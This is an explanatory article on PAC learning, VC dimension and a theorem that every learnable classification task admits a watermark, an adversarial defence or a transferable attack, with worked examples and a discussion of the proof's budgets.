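# Which learning tasks admit a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack, and what VC dimension decides

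## What are learning tasks, sample complexity and VC dimension?

Someone who trains a classifier may want to mark it as their own (a watermark) or protect it from hostile inputs (an adversarial defence), while an opponent may look for one attack that fools every classifier built within some limit on resources (a transferable attack). *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proved that every learnable classification task admits at least one of the three. We can partly tell which from a number called the VC dimension.

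### PAC learning

The standard mathematical model of learning from examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Inputs come from a set X, and every input has one correct label, 0 or 1. The function h that gives the correct labels is the ground truth. The learner does not know h, but does know a class H of functions that contains it. An unknown probability distribution D over X produces inputs independently of one another, and the learner sees m of them together with their labels. It then outputs a model f, whose error is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input:

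err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

In PAC learning, "approximately" refers to ε, the largest error f is allowed, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the learner misses this target because it drew a bad sample; 1 − δ is the confidence. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines the sample complexity of H as the smallest m for which some learner reaches error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is and whichever function in H is the ground truth. This guarantee covers only fresh inputs from the same D, so PAC learning alone does not limit f's error on inputs that an attacker chooses.

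A simple example is learning a threshold on a line, where the function h_t labels a number x with 1 if x ≥ t and with 0 otherwise. The learner uses the smallest example labelled 1 as its threshold, so it errs only on inputs between t and that example. Let S be the interval starting at t that has probability ε under D, assuming no single point has positive probability. (If less than ε lies to the right of t, the error is below ε anyway.) The error exceeds ε only if all m examples miss S, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). So m = ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep this probability at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 examples.

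### Shattering and VC dimension

H contains infinitely many thresholds, yet 461 examples are enough. The number of examples needed depends on how many different labellings the functions in H produce on a finite set of points, not on how many functions H contains. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this into a measure in 1971. H shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k ways of labelling them, some function in H produces that labelling. The VC dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. So d is at least k if H shatters at least one set of k points, and at most k if it shatters no set of k + 1 points.

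Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the threshold t falls. With two points a < b, no threshold labels a with 1 and b with 0.

Intervals, which label the points inside [u, v] with 1 and all others with 0, have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. Given three points a < b < c, an interval that contains a and c also contains b, so no interval can label them 1, 0, 1.

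Lines through the centre of a circle also have VC dimension 2. Here the inputs are points on the circle, and a direction w gives label 1 to the half of the circle that faces it and 0 to the other half. Two points at 0° and 90° can be shattered, because the directions 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° give them the labellings 11, 01, 00 and 10. Three points cannot be shattered. As w turns once around the circle, each point changes its label twice, so there are at most six changes and therefore at most six labellings, but shattering three points requires eight.

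For a finite class there is a quick upper bound. Shattering k points takes 2^k different labellings, hence at least 2^k different functions, so 2^k ≤ |H| and

d ≤ log2 |H|.

If every function in H can be described in b bits, then |H| ≤ 2^b and d ≤ b. The class of all functions on n-bit inputs attains this bound, with 2^(2^n) members and VC dimension 2^n. For thresholds on the n-bit integers, the bound is loose. There are 2^n + 1 of them, so the bound is about n, but d is 1. The VC dimension on n-bit inputs is always finite because there are only 2^n points to shatter, so "bounded" has to mean the stronger condition that d grows at most polynomially in n.

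### How many examples are enough

The argument for thresholds carries over to any finite class. Fix one function with error above ε. It agrees with all m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over the whole class, the probability that any such bad function survives is at most |H| e^(−εm), which is below δ once

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A learner that outputs any function in H with no mistakes on the sample then has error at most ε with high probability. When H is infinite, the sum over its functions no longer gives a usable bound, so we use the VC dimension d instead. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) states a classical result that the probability that some function in H with error above ε agrees with all m examples is at most 2(13/ε)^(2d) · e^(−εm/4). The factor (13/ε)^(2d) replaces |H|. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives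 a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Conversely, no learner can succeed with far fewer than d/ε examples. To see why, take d points that H shatters. Let D put probability 1 − 8ε on one of them and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1, the light points. Choose the labels of the light points by coin flips, which we can do because H contains every labelling. A learner with fewer than (d − 1)/(16ε) examples will on average have seen fewer than half of the light points. It can only guess the labels of the rest, and half its guesses are wrong, which leaves an error of about 8ε · ½ · ½ = 2ε. Hanneke cites the rigorous bound from the literature, (d − 1)/(32ε), which holds for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. A separate term, ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), accounts for the required confidence.

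So the sample complexity is finite exactly when d is finite, a result commonly called the Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning (*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, 2025). The two bounds differed by a factor of ln(1/ε) until 2015, when Hanneke got the exact order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and taking their majority vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that three classifiers are enough. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, picks a function in H that fits each block, and predicts by majority vote. The resulting classifier need not belong to H, which matters because *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) reports that learners that must output a member of H cannot avoid the logarithmic factor in general.

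With d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the explicit bounds come to the following.

| Bound | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by every learner | max{(d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ)} | 456 |
| Enough for any function that fits the sample | smallest m with (2/m)(d log2(2em/d) + log2(2/δ)) ≤ ε | about 29,500 |
| Enough for Hanneke's vote | (1800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)) | about 3.15 million |
| Enough for the vote of three | 10^7 (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | about 14.6 billion |

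The methods with the best order have by far the worst guarantees here because their proofs use large constants, which nobody has tried very hard to shrink. Hanneke admits that his are large. At d = 10 and δ = 0.01, his guarantee becomes better than the plain one only for ε below 2^(−1500). In the lower bound, the 456 comes entirely from the confidence term. The term with d gives 28, and becomes the larger one only when d reaches about 147. One can safely say that a class with d = 10 needs between 456 and 29,500 examples at this accuracy, and that the order d/ε is right up to logarithms and the confidence term.

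All of this assumes noise-free labels from a ground truth inside H. Without that assumption, the number of samples needed rises to order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). At ε = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many samples.

### Data and computation are separate costs

The upper bounds above rely on finding a function in H that fits the sample, which may be very hard to do. An empirical risk minimiser, or ERM, is a procedure that returns a function in H with the fewest errors on given data. In the noise-free case the fewest possible is zero, so an ERM returns a function that agrees with every example. The VC dimension bounds the number of examples an ERM needs, but not the time it takes.

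For some classes, it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits the data. A linear separator that fits is a solution to a system of linear inequalities, which polynomial-time algorithms can find. The task is probably much harder for circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Głuch and colleagues count at most (3s²)^s different circuits with s gates, since each gate has a type and two incoming wires. For s = 100 this gives at most about 10^448 circuits. By the log2 |H| bound the VC dimension is at most 1,487, and by the finite-class bound a small data set of about 104,000 examples is enough for ε = δ = 0.01. Checking every circuit to find one that fits these examples is infeasible, and there is good reason to doubt that a much faster method exists for circuits in general. If secure pseudorandom functions exist (functions that small circuits compute but that no efficient observer can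 tell from random ones), then no polynomial-time learner can handle all circuits of polynomial size.

Voting does not avoid the search for a function that fits the sample. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) points out that optimal learners of this kind call an ERM as a subroutine, so their running time depends on the ERM's. In Hanneke's method, splitting the sample is fast, and the search for a fitting function is the only step that can take long.

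Extra data can sometimes make up for limited computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* recounts a result of Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, who built a class with small VC dimension that a learner with unlimited time can learn from few examples. A fast learner can also learn the class but, under cryptographic assumptions, needs far more examples. The same class can therefore have two sample complexities, one for each kind of learner, and the VC dimension determines only the one for learners with unlimited time.

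### Learning tasks

PAC learning is a worst-case notion because the learner must succeed for every D and every h in H. The results on watermarks, defences and attacks use an average-case notion. Głuch and colleagues define a learning task as a sequence L_1, L_2, …, with one entry for each input length n. Each L_n is a probability distribution over pairs (D, h), where D is a distribution over n-bit inputs and h is a ground truth on them. First, one pair is drawn from L_n. Everybody knows L_n, but they can learn about the drawn pair only through labelled samples. The task is learnable to error ε with confidence 1 − δ if some learner within a stated size limit has, for all large enough n, probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a model with error at most ε. This probability is over both the draw of the pair and the samples.

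We can turn the lines through the centre of a circle into a learning task by placing the 2^n possible inputs at the corners of a regular polygon on the circle, making D uniform over them, and drawing the direction w uniformly at random. Because the class has VC dimension 2, on the order of 1/ε examples (up to a logarithmic factor) are enough to find a direction with error at most ε.

A learning task draws the pair of D and h at random because a circuit could store the answers for a single fixed pair. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) explain in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a follow-up with the same first author, that the parties are circuits, and a circuit may have any information about its input length n wired into it. If the task is learnable, some model of low error exists, and with a fixed pair a "learner" with that model built in could print it without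 looking at any examples. In the circle task, a stored direction doesn't help, because its error against a random w averages one half. Similarly, in cryptography a circuit can store a fixed secret key but not one that is freshly drawn.

A task has VC dimension d when every ground truth that L_n can produce belongs to a class of VC dimension d. The PAC upper bounds hold for every pair (D, h), including a random one, so about d/ε examples (up to logarithms and the confidence term) are enough to learn such a task. The lower bound does not carry over, because it relies on a D chosen to make learning hard, and L_n may never produce that D. Suppose h is a uniformly random function on n bits, so that the class of possible ground truths has VC dimension 2^n, but D puts all its weight on one input. One example is then enough to learn the task, even though its VC dimension is enormous. Głuch and colleagues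 chose their definition partly with deep neural networks in mind, since the function classes of these networks are too rich for the standard PAC bounds to be informative.

### Circuit size and indistinguishability

The size of a circuit is its number of gates, including input gates. Up to logarithmic factors, it matches the running time of the algorithm that the circuit implements. Learning theory usually calls a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time. This criterion is too coarse to distinguish a party of size S from an opponent of size √S, because both may be polynomial, so the definitions use explicit size functions S(n).

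A circuit's size also limits how many examples it can read. An example consists of n input bits and a label, and each bit takes up an input gate, so a circuit of size S can read at most S/(n + 1) examples. With n = 256 and S = 1,000,000, the limit is 3,891 examples. An opponent with √S = 1,000 gates can read at most three. Głuch and colleagues track only size and leave sample counts for later work. Their follow-up paper separately counts the examples each party draws.

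The remaining notion, indistinguishability, defines precisely when a hostile input looks natural. It uses a guessing game with two distributions, D0 and D1. A sender flips a fair coin b and draws x from D_b. A circuit C, the distinguisher, receives x and guesses b. If C is right with probability ½ + γ, its advantage is γ. The distributions are γ-indistinguishable for circuits of size S if no circuit of that size has an advantage above γ. Equivalently, for every such circuit, the probabilities of outputting 1 on D0 and on D1 differ by at most 2γ.

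Two distributions can pass this test even when they are far apart. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits. It has at most 2^128 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all 256-bit strings, so a circuit large enough to store them all can tell them from truly random strings almost every time, giving it an advantage close to ½. But if the generator is secure, a circuit of feasible size does barely better than random guessing. The size bound is therefore part of the definition, and circuits of size S can easily tell apart two distributions that are indistinguishable for circuits of size √S.

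## What does it mean for a task to admit a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack?

Each of the three schemes is a game between two parties, Alice and Bob, that starts after the learning task produces its pair (D, h). Alice sends a batch x = (x1, …, xq) of test inputs. She is the owner of a model in the watermark game and the attacker in the other two. Bob answers the batch or judges whether it is natural. In each game, one party is fixed, and the task admits the scheme if that party has a single strategy that wins against every opponent up to a given circuit size.

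"Every opponent" includes circuits with the fixed party's whole procedure built in, so only the fixed party's samples and coin flips are secret. In the framework of Głuch and colleagues, the parties agree beforehand on a class of functions, such as neural networks of one architecture. Whoever receives a model also gets its full description.

If Bob answers the batch with labels y, his error is the fraction he gets wrong:

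err(x, y) = (number of i with y_i ≠ h(x_i)) / q.

The conditions below are probabilistic. In the definitions, c is the probability of an event that should happen often, s is the probability of an event that should happen rarely, and s < c is required.

### Watermark

Alice uses a circuit of size S_A to train a model f and prepare a batch x. She gives both to Bob, who uses a circuit of smaller size S_B and returns labels y. The scheme is a watermark if it meets four conditions.

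- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε, with probability at least l.
- Uniqueness: some circuit of size S_A returns labels with err(x, y) ≤ 2ε, with probability at least c.
- Unremovability: every circuit of size up to S_B returns such labels with probability at most s.
- Undetectability: for every circuit B of size up to S_B that outputs one bit, |Pr[B(f, x′) = 0] − Pr[B(f, x) = 0]| ≤ s/2, where x′ is a natural batch.

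Correctness ensures that the marked model is still useful. The threshold of 2ε allows for chance variation between batches. On a natural batch, a model with error at most ε makes at most εq mistakes on average, and when q is large it rarely makes more than 2εq. With ε = 0.01 and q = 1,600, the chance of more than 32 mistakes is at most e^(−εq/3), which is below 0.5%.

Uniqueness protects people who trained their own model. Without it, Alice could send a batch on which everyone makes mistakes and accuse them of theft. But the formal condition covers only one procedure for training from scratch, so someone who trained independently in another way could still fail the test.

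Unremovability covers anything a copier might do to f, such as retraining parts of it, pruning it, smoothing its answers or discarding it. If running f fits within S_B, the copier can also answer with f unchanged, so f itself must err on more than 2ε of the batch with probability at least 1 − s. In effect, Alice has planted errors in f that natural inputs rarely trigger, and the batch consists of inputs that trigger them.

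Uniqueness and unremovability together require S_B to be smaller than S_A. Otherwise the circuit that answers well under uniqueness would be among those that must answer badly. This restriction is sensible, since a thief who can train a model from scratch has little reason to steal one. But unremovability applies to every small Bob, including one who has never looked at f. A failed test therefore doesn't prove copying, because Bob may have trained his own model with too few resources.

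Undetectability limits how well a copier can recognise the test inputs. Small copiers fail the test whether or not they recognise it, but outside the game a copier who recognised the test inputs could refuse to answer them and go on using f for everything else. A difference of s/2 between the two probabilities is an advantage of s/4 in the guessing game for indistinguishability.

### Adversarial defence

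Here Bob moves first. He trains a model f within size S_B and sends it to Alice, who studies it and replies with a batch x. Bob then outputs a flag b, where b = 1 means he believes the batch is not natural. A defence meets three conditions.

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε, with probability at least l.
- Completeness: if x is a natural batch, b = 0 with probability at least c.
- Soundness: for every Alice of size up to S_A, the event that err(x, f(x)) > 7ε and b = 0 has probability at most s.

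Soundness allows f to be wrong on hostile inputs, as long as Bob notices when it gets many of them wrong. Completeness stops him from meeting this condition by flagging everything. The requirement s < c also excludes a Bob who decides by tossing a fair coin, since that gives completeness with c = ½ and soundness with s = ½.

Soundness and completeness already imply that f is fairly accurate. If f erred on well over a 7ε fraction of natural inputs, Alice could break soundness by sending Bob a batch of natural inputs, since completeness requires that he usually leave such a batch unflagged. Correctness lowers the bound on f's error to ε.

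The 7 comes from the proof that one of the three schemes always exists. The defence in that proof compares f(x) with a second set of labels and flags the batch when they differ on more than 3ε of it. So if f is wrong on more than 7ε of an unflagged batch, the second set is wrong on more than 4ε of it. The proof only needs this error to exceed 2ε, so 5ε would have been enough for this step.

The circle task from the previous section, where the ground truth is a line through the centre, has a simple defence. Suppose Bob learns a line with error at most ε = 0.01. His line is then at most 1.8° away from the true one, so f errs only on points within 1.8° of either end of his line. These two strips cover 7.2°, or 2% of the circle. Bob flags a batch if more than 7% of its points fall in the strips. With q = 100, this happens to a natural batch about once in a thousand times. A batch on which f errs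 more than 7% of the time always triggers the flag, because all of f's mistakes are in the strips. The defence can miss such a batch only if Bob's line has error above 0.01, however large Alice's circuit is.

### Transferable attack

In this game, Alice sends a batch x without seeing any of Bob's models. Bob trains any model he likes within size S_B, looks at the batch and answers it. The formal definition has two conditions.

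- Transferability: for every Bob of size up to S_B, err(x, y) > 2ε with probability at least c.
- Undetectability: for every circuit B of size up to S_B that outputs one bit, |Pr[B(x′) = 0] − Pr[B(x) = 0]| ≤ s/2, with x′ again a natural batch.

Transferability and undetectability are each easy to achieve alone. If all natural inputs start with the bit 0 and inputs starting with 1 have random labels, Alice can achieve transferability by sending a batch of inputs that start with 1. Bob's samples contain no information about their labels, so he gets about half of them wrong, but he can detect the attack by checking the first bit. Alice can achieve undetectability by sending a batch of natural inputs, but a Bob who has learned the task answers those well.

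The circle task shows how the two conditions conflict. Alice can learn the line accurately and send only points very close to it, which are the hardest for Bob. But those points cluster at two places on the circle, and Bob can detect that. An attack needs inputs that Bob finds hard but cannot recognise as hard, and the known examples use encryption to hide which inputs are hard.

The informal definition in the body of the same paper differs from the formal one in two ways. First, it requires that a circuit of size S_B can learn the task to error ε. Without this condition, forwarding a natural batch would count as an attack on any task that nobody can learn. In the formal version, the condition appears instead in the theorems that use the definition. Second, the informal definition requires transferability only against Bobs of size S_A, while it keeps S_B for undetectability. This looks like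 a slip, since *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, a poster by Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan that describes an earlier version, already uses the defender's own time limit for both conditions. The difference matters when Alice has the smaller budget, because only the formal definition then requires her to fool defenders with more resources than she has.

| | Watermark | Adversarial defence | Transferable attack |
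|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed party | Alice, size S_A | Bob, size S_B | Alice, size S_A |
| Must win against | every Bob up to size S_B | every Alice up to size S_A | every Bob up to size S_B |
| Opening message | f and x, from Alice | f, from Bob | x, from Alice |
| Reply | labels y | batch x, then Bob's flag b | labels y |
| Error that counts | above 2ε on x | above 7ε on x | above 2ε on x |
| Someone must do well on x | yes, a circuit of size S_A | no | no |

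### An attack strong enough to exclude a defence

Głuch and colleagues say that a transferable attack, which works against every defender of a certain size, rules out an adversarial defence of that size. The proof is short, but it needs a stronger attack than the definition guarantees.

Suppose a defence has probabilities c and s, and an attack has probabilities c′ and s′. Suppose also that the attack is small enough that the defence must withstand it, and that Bob's whole procedure (training f, answering with f and setting the flag) is small enough that the attack must fool it. Finally, suppose that the attack causes error above 7ε, not just 2ε, with probability c′. Alice runs the attack against the defence and ignores the f that Bob sends her.

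1. Answering with f is one of the strategies that the attack must beat, so err(x, f(x)) > 7ε with probability at least c′.
2. By completeness, Bob flags a natural batch with probability at most 1 − c. By undetectability, he flags Alice's batch with probability at most 1 − c + s′/2.
3. So the batch causes error above 7ε and goes unflagged with probability at least c′ − (1 − c) − s′/2.

Soundness allows this event a probability of at most s. The attack and the defence therefore cannot both exist if

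c + c′ − 1 − s′/2 > s.

With c = c′ = 0.95 and s = s′ = 0.05, the left side is 0.875 and the contradiction is clear. The constants in the existence theorem are much weaker. For the attack they are c′ = 3/24 and s′ = 19/24, which violate the definition's requirement that s′ be smaller than c′. For the defence they are c = 13/24 and s = 11/24. The left side is then about −0.73, so these guarantees do not rule out a task having both an attack and a defence.

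An attack that makes every defender err on 3ε of the batch meets the definition of a transferable attack, but it does not violate soundness at the same ε, because the attack threshold is 2ε and the soundness threshold is 7ε. Such an attack still excludes more accurate defences. If a defence has error parameter ε′ ≤ 2ε/7, then 7ε′ is at most 2ε, so an attack with error above 2ε is enough for the first step.

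### Why the absence of an attack is not a defence

The absence of a transferable attack does not by itself guarantee a defence. It means that for every Alice there is some Bob who either answers her batch well or detects it, whereas a defence requires a single Bob who copes with every Alice. Gluch and colleagues stress this difference in quantifier order in their 2026 follow-up, since it means that attack and defence are not negations of each other.

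A schematic example shows how a task can have neither a defence nor a transferable attack when Alice and Bob have equal budgets. Suppose the task has 1,000 weak spots, which look natural to anyone who has not prepared for them, and each party can store 100. No attack fools every Bob, because whichever 100 spots Alice exploits, some Bob has patched exactly those. Every Bob also leaves 900 spots open, and some Alice uses one of them, so no defence withstands every Alice. If Alice can store all 1,000 spots and picks among them at random, every Bob who can still store only 100 errs on at least 90% of her inputs, so she has a transferable attack. If Bob can store all 1,000, he has a defence.

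So a larger budget for the fixed party can close the gap between the two statements, and the existence theorem relies on this when it combines many small circuits into one larger one. The example is only about logic, however. Nobody has built a classification task that behaves this way, and Gluch and colleagues list whether one exists as an open question.

The two games also differ in timing. In a defence, Bob must publish his model f first, so Alice can search it for mistakes, whereas in a transferable attack he sees the batch before committing to anything, and Alice has not seen his model. The follow-up therefore adds an intermediate notion, the active adversarial defence, in which Bob publishes a model but may do more work after the batch arrives.

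### How the 2026 definitions differ

The follow-up keeps the games but changes the scoring. Bob now flags each input separately, and the flag rate is the fraction of the batch that he flags. His defence consists of a model f, a published rule for setting flags, and a private string containing all the randomness the rule uses. The model must still have error below ε with high probability. The follow-up replaces completeness and soundness with the requirement that, for every Alice up to the size limit, at least one of the following holds.

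- Robustness: the expected error of f on her batch is below a bound s_AD.
- Distinguishability: the expected flag rates on her batch and on a natural batch differ, on average over Bob's training, by at least c_AD.

The definition does not limit how often Bob flags natural inputs. A rule that flags 50% of natural inputs and 51% of Alice's satisfies distinguishability with c_AD = 0.01, even if f gets all of her inputs wrong. Such a rule provides statistical evidence but can't be used to filter single inputs, and reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would take on the order of 10,000 inputs from the same source. The older defence gives a guarantee about each batch, which is closer to what "defence" suggests.

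An old defence always yields a new one. Take batches of one input, and suppose Alice's flag rate is within γ of the natural rate, so that Bob has not distinguished her. Bob then flags her input with probability at most 1 − c + γ. The chance that f is wrong on an input he leaves unflagged is at most s. Adding these up,

Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ s + (1 − c) + γ.

With c = 0.99, s = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, f is wrong on at most 3% of her inputs, so it is robust. The converse does not follow in the same way, because there is no limit on how often the new defence may flag natural inputs.

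In the circle task, Bob can now flag every point in his two strips, which flags about 2% of natural inputs. If Alice makes f err on 10% of her inputs, he flags at least 10% of her inputs, a difference of eight percentage points (ignoring the rare cases in which training fails). This is a defence with s_AD = 0.10 and c_AD = 0.08.

Under the new definition of a transferable attack, against every Bob of size S_B, the expected error must be at least c_TA and the two flag rates must differ by less than s_TA. The 2ε is gone, and S_B is now clearly the bound for both conditions. An attack for batches of q inputs also gives one for any smaller batch, since Alice can send a random subset of the q inputs. The proof that an attack excludes a defence is also simpler, because c_TA ≥ s_AD contradicts robustness and s_TA ≤ c_AD contradicts distinguishability. The distinguishability step works if Bob knows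 whether his rule's flag rate will rise or fall. Otherwise it can fail, because the defence may count a flag rate that rises after some training runs and falls after others, while the attack's condition averages over all runs, where rises and falls can cancel.

Both papers let a scheme work at only some input lengths, and measure the share of lengths up to n at which it works. The earlier paper requires this share to stay above a given level for all large n (a lim inf), while the later one only requires it to reach that level infinitely often (a lim sup). The change repairs a small gap. Suppose that at every length at least one of three schemes works. Which scheme works could alternate over longer and longer stretches, so that each one's share repeatedly falls close to zero and none meets the earlier requirement. But for every n at least one share is a third or more, so at least one of the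 three schemes must reach a third infinitely often.

### What these words meant before

The watermark comes from the idea of a trigger set, a set of specially made inputs on which the owner trains a model to give chosen outputs. Adi and colleagues published this method in 2018 in *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*. To check a suspect model, the owner queries it on those inputs and sees whether it gives the chosen outputs. The weakness in the title is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs set off, which is normally a form of attack. With only two labels, the new definition is close to Adi's method, since a planted wrong answer is both a chosen output and an error, but it requires much stronger guarantees. According to Głuch and colleagues, Adi's method has experimental support for undetectability and uniqueness but no guarantee of unremovability. A copier who retrains the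 model might erase the planted behaviour, and experiments with known removal methods cannot rule out a better one.

A defence has usually meant protection against small perturbations. Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data, and certified defences prove that a model's answer stays the same within a set distance of a given input. Here distance plays no role. Alice's only constraint is that her inputs must look natural to Bob, who may flag an input instead of answering it correctly. Neither guarantee implies the other. A model that is stable around natural inputs may still fail on hostile inputs far from all of them. In the circle task, no useful classifier can be stable for points right next to its dividing line, but Bob still has a defence because he can flag those points.

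In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues studied a form of detection closer to the new definitions, in which a learner may abstain on arbitrary test inputs. Their learner must have low error on the inputs it answers and rarely abstain on natural ones, whereas the 2026 defence needs only robustness or distinguishability for each attacker. Their learner sees the test batch before it commits to its answers, and their attacker has unlimited computation.

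Researchers originally used "transfer" to describe their observation that an input built to fool one particular network often fooled another. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues found that this does not always happen, even when both models are accurate but not robust. In the new sense, an attack does not need a source model, though Alice may train one. Her batch has to fool every circuit of size S_B, including circuits that nobody has built. Tests on existing models cannot establish this, so the known transferable attacks rely on proofs under cryptographic assumptions. Finding one small defender who answers well or can tell the batch from a natural one is enough to refute a claimed attack.

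## Must every classification task admit at least one of the three?

Every learnable classification task admits a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack, with two qualifications. The party that gets the scheme needs roughly the square of its opponents' circuit size, and the scheme that exists may change from one input length to the next. Głuch and colleagues published the theorem in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025. Their proof puts all circuits up to a given size into one finite game between Alice and Bob, and the outcome of the game determines which scheme exists. A few steps of the printed proof do not fully establish what the theorem claims. Most need only small repairs, but repairing one of them changes the budgets in the attack case.

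### The theorem and its budgets

Fix an error ε below ½, a failure probability δ below 1/48 and a size function S(n). Suppose that circuits of size O(√S/log S) can learn the task to error ε with confidence 1 − δ, and that they are large enough to hold a model's description (m bits) and a batch (q·n bits). Then at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack exists "with frequency ⅓", meaning at about a third or more of all input lengths.

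| | Watermark | Adversarial defence | Transferable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fixed party | S (Alice) | O(S) (Bob) | S (Alice) |
| Size of the opponents | o(√S/log S) | o(√S/log S) | S |
| Published model has error at most ε | 10/24 | 47/48 | no model |
| Should happen often (c) | uniqueness, 21/24 | completeness, 13/24 | transferability, 3/24 |
| Should happen rarely (s) | unremovability and undetectability, 19/24 | soundness, 11/24 | undetectability, 19/24 |

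The o(…) means that the opponents' size becomes negligible compared with √S/log S as n grows. The proof needs this slack because it repeatedly builds a slightly larger circuit around an opponent.

The room condition forces S to be large. With n = 256 and q = 1,600, a batch takes 409,600 bits. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, S must be about 4·10^14 before there is room for a model.

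Głuch and colleagues also give an informal version of the theorem in the body of the paper. It allows the learner to have size S, while the formal version allows only √S/log S. The formal version is the reliable one, because the proof runs the learner inside one of the small circuits. If learning a task takes 10^9 gates, the formal theorem applies only once S reaches about 5·10^21. The informal version also omits the constants, and frequency appears only in a footnote.

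### One game for all circuits

To get from a different Bob for every Alice to one Bob who copes with them all, the proof uses the min-max theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is a matrix M with a row i for each strategy of Alice and a column j for each strategy of Bob. The entry M_ij is the payoff, which Alice wants to be small and Bob wants to be large. Each player may also choose at random among their strategies, with probabilities p for Alice and r for Bob. The theorem is

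min over p of max over j of Σ_i p(i) M_ij = max over r of min over i of Σ_j r(j) M_ij.

The common number v is the value of the game. Alice has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff at or below v whatever Bob plays, and Bob has one that keeps it at or above v whatever Alice plays.

The previous section's example with 1,000 weak spots shows the effect of mixing strategies. The payoff is the probability that Bob answers Alice's input correctly. If Alice picks a spot at random, any Bob who can patch only 100 spots answers correctly at most 10% of the time. A Bob who patches a random 100 answers correctly 10% of the time against any Alice, so the value of the game is 10%. The remaining problem is the size of Alice's mixture, because one circuit has to contain all its strategies. Ten Alices who each store a different 100 spots are enough here, so the combined circuit is about ten times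 as large as a single Alice.

In the game behind the theorem, every circuit of size s is a strategy, with s of order √S/log S. Alice's circuits read labelled samples and output a model f and a batch x. Bob's circuits receive f and x and output labels y and a flag b. The payoff is the average of two probabilities, one for a batch that Alice made and one for a natural batch:

P_hostile = Pr[err(f) > ε, or err(x, y) ≤ 2ε, or b = 1]

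P_natural = Pr[err(f) > ε, or both err(x, y) ≤ 2ε and b = 0]

On Alice's batch, Bob scores if he answers well or raises the flag. On a natural batch, he scores only if he answers well and does not raise the flag. He scores on both batches if Alice's model is inaccurate, so she has a reason to supply an accurate one.

Bob can always get about ½ by copying f's answers and never flagging, because he then almost always scores on natural batches when f is accurate and the batch is large. The value therefore lies between about ½ and 1, and the proof splits this range at 19/24 (about 0.79). If the value is above 19/24, Bob does well enough for a defence, and if it is below, Alice has a watermark or an attack.

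### Where the quadratic gap comes from

An optimal mixture might use every circuit in the game, and there are far too many of them to fit into one circuit. In 1994 Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list is nearly as good. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently. Suppose the opponent has N strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then for any η > 0 and any

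k ≥ ln N / (2η²)

a player has a list of k strategies, possibly with repeats, such that picking one uniformly at random comes within η of the value against every opponent.

We draw the list at random from Alice's optimal mixture. Against any fixed Bob, her k payoffs are independent and each has expectation at most v. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average exceeds v + η with probability at most e^(−2kη²). For k above the bound, this probability is less than 1/N, so the expected number of Bobs against whom the average exceeds v + η is below 1. The actual number is an integer, so it is 0 for some list. The argument for Bob's mixture is the same.

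Now we can count the gates.

1. There are at most (3s²)^s circuits of size s, so log2 N ≤ 3s log2 s.
2. For a fixed η, the list therefore needs k = O(s log s) circuits.
3. Each has s gates, which makes O(s² log s) gates in total.
4. Głuch and colleagues allow a further factor of log k for the gates that select one circuit at random, which gives O(s² log² s).

With s = √S/log S, the last expression is of order S. The fixed party gets a circuit of size S while the opponents keep size s, so the gap is roughly quadratic. The printed calculation has log³ s instead of log² s, which would exceed S by a logarithmic factor, but the follow-up by Gluch and colleagues has the exponent 2. The factor for selection can be avoided, because switching on one of k circuits and passing on its output takes only a few gates per output bit. The total can therefore stay at O(s² log s).

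The hidden constant is large. For s = 1,000 there are up to N = 10^6477 circuits, so ln N is about 14,900. Głuch and colleagues choose η = 1/32, so the list needs 512 · ln N, or about 7.6 million circuits, with about 7.6 billion gates in total.

Another application in Lipton and Young's paper shows why the gap is quadratic and not smaller. It considers a game between inputs and circuits for one fixed function on n bits. If the function is hard enough, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s errs at least one sixth of the time. A circuit can store this list in about 9sn bits, so it only needs to be larger than its opponents by a factor of order n. Alice can't store hard inputs this way, because the ground truth is drawn only after her circuit is fixed. Each entry on her list has to be a whole circuit that computes a batch from fresh samples, which takes s gates, while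 an input takes only n bits. Whether a cleverer argument could avoid this extra size for classification tasks is open.

### When Bob wins: building the defence

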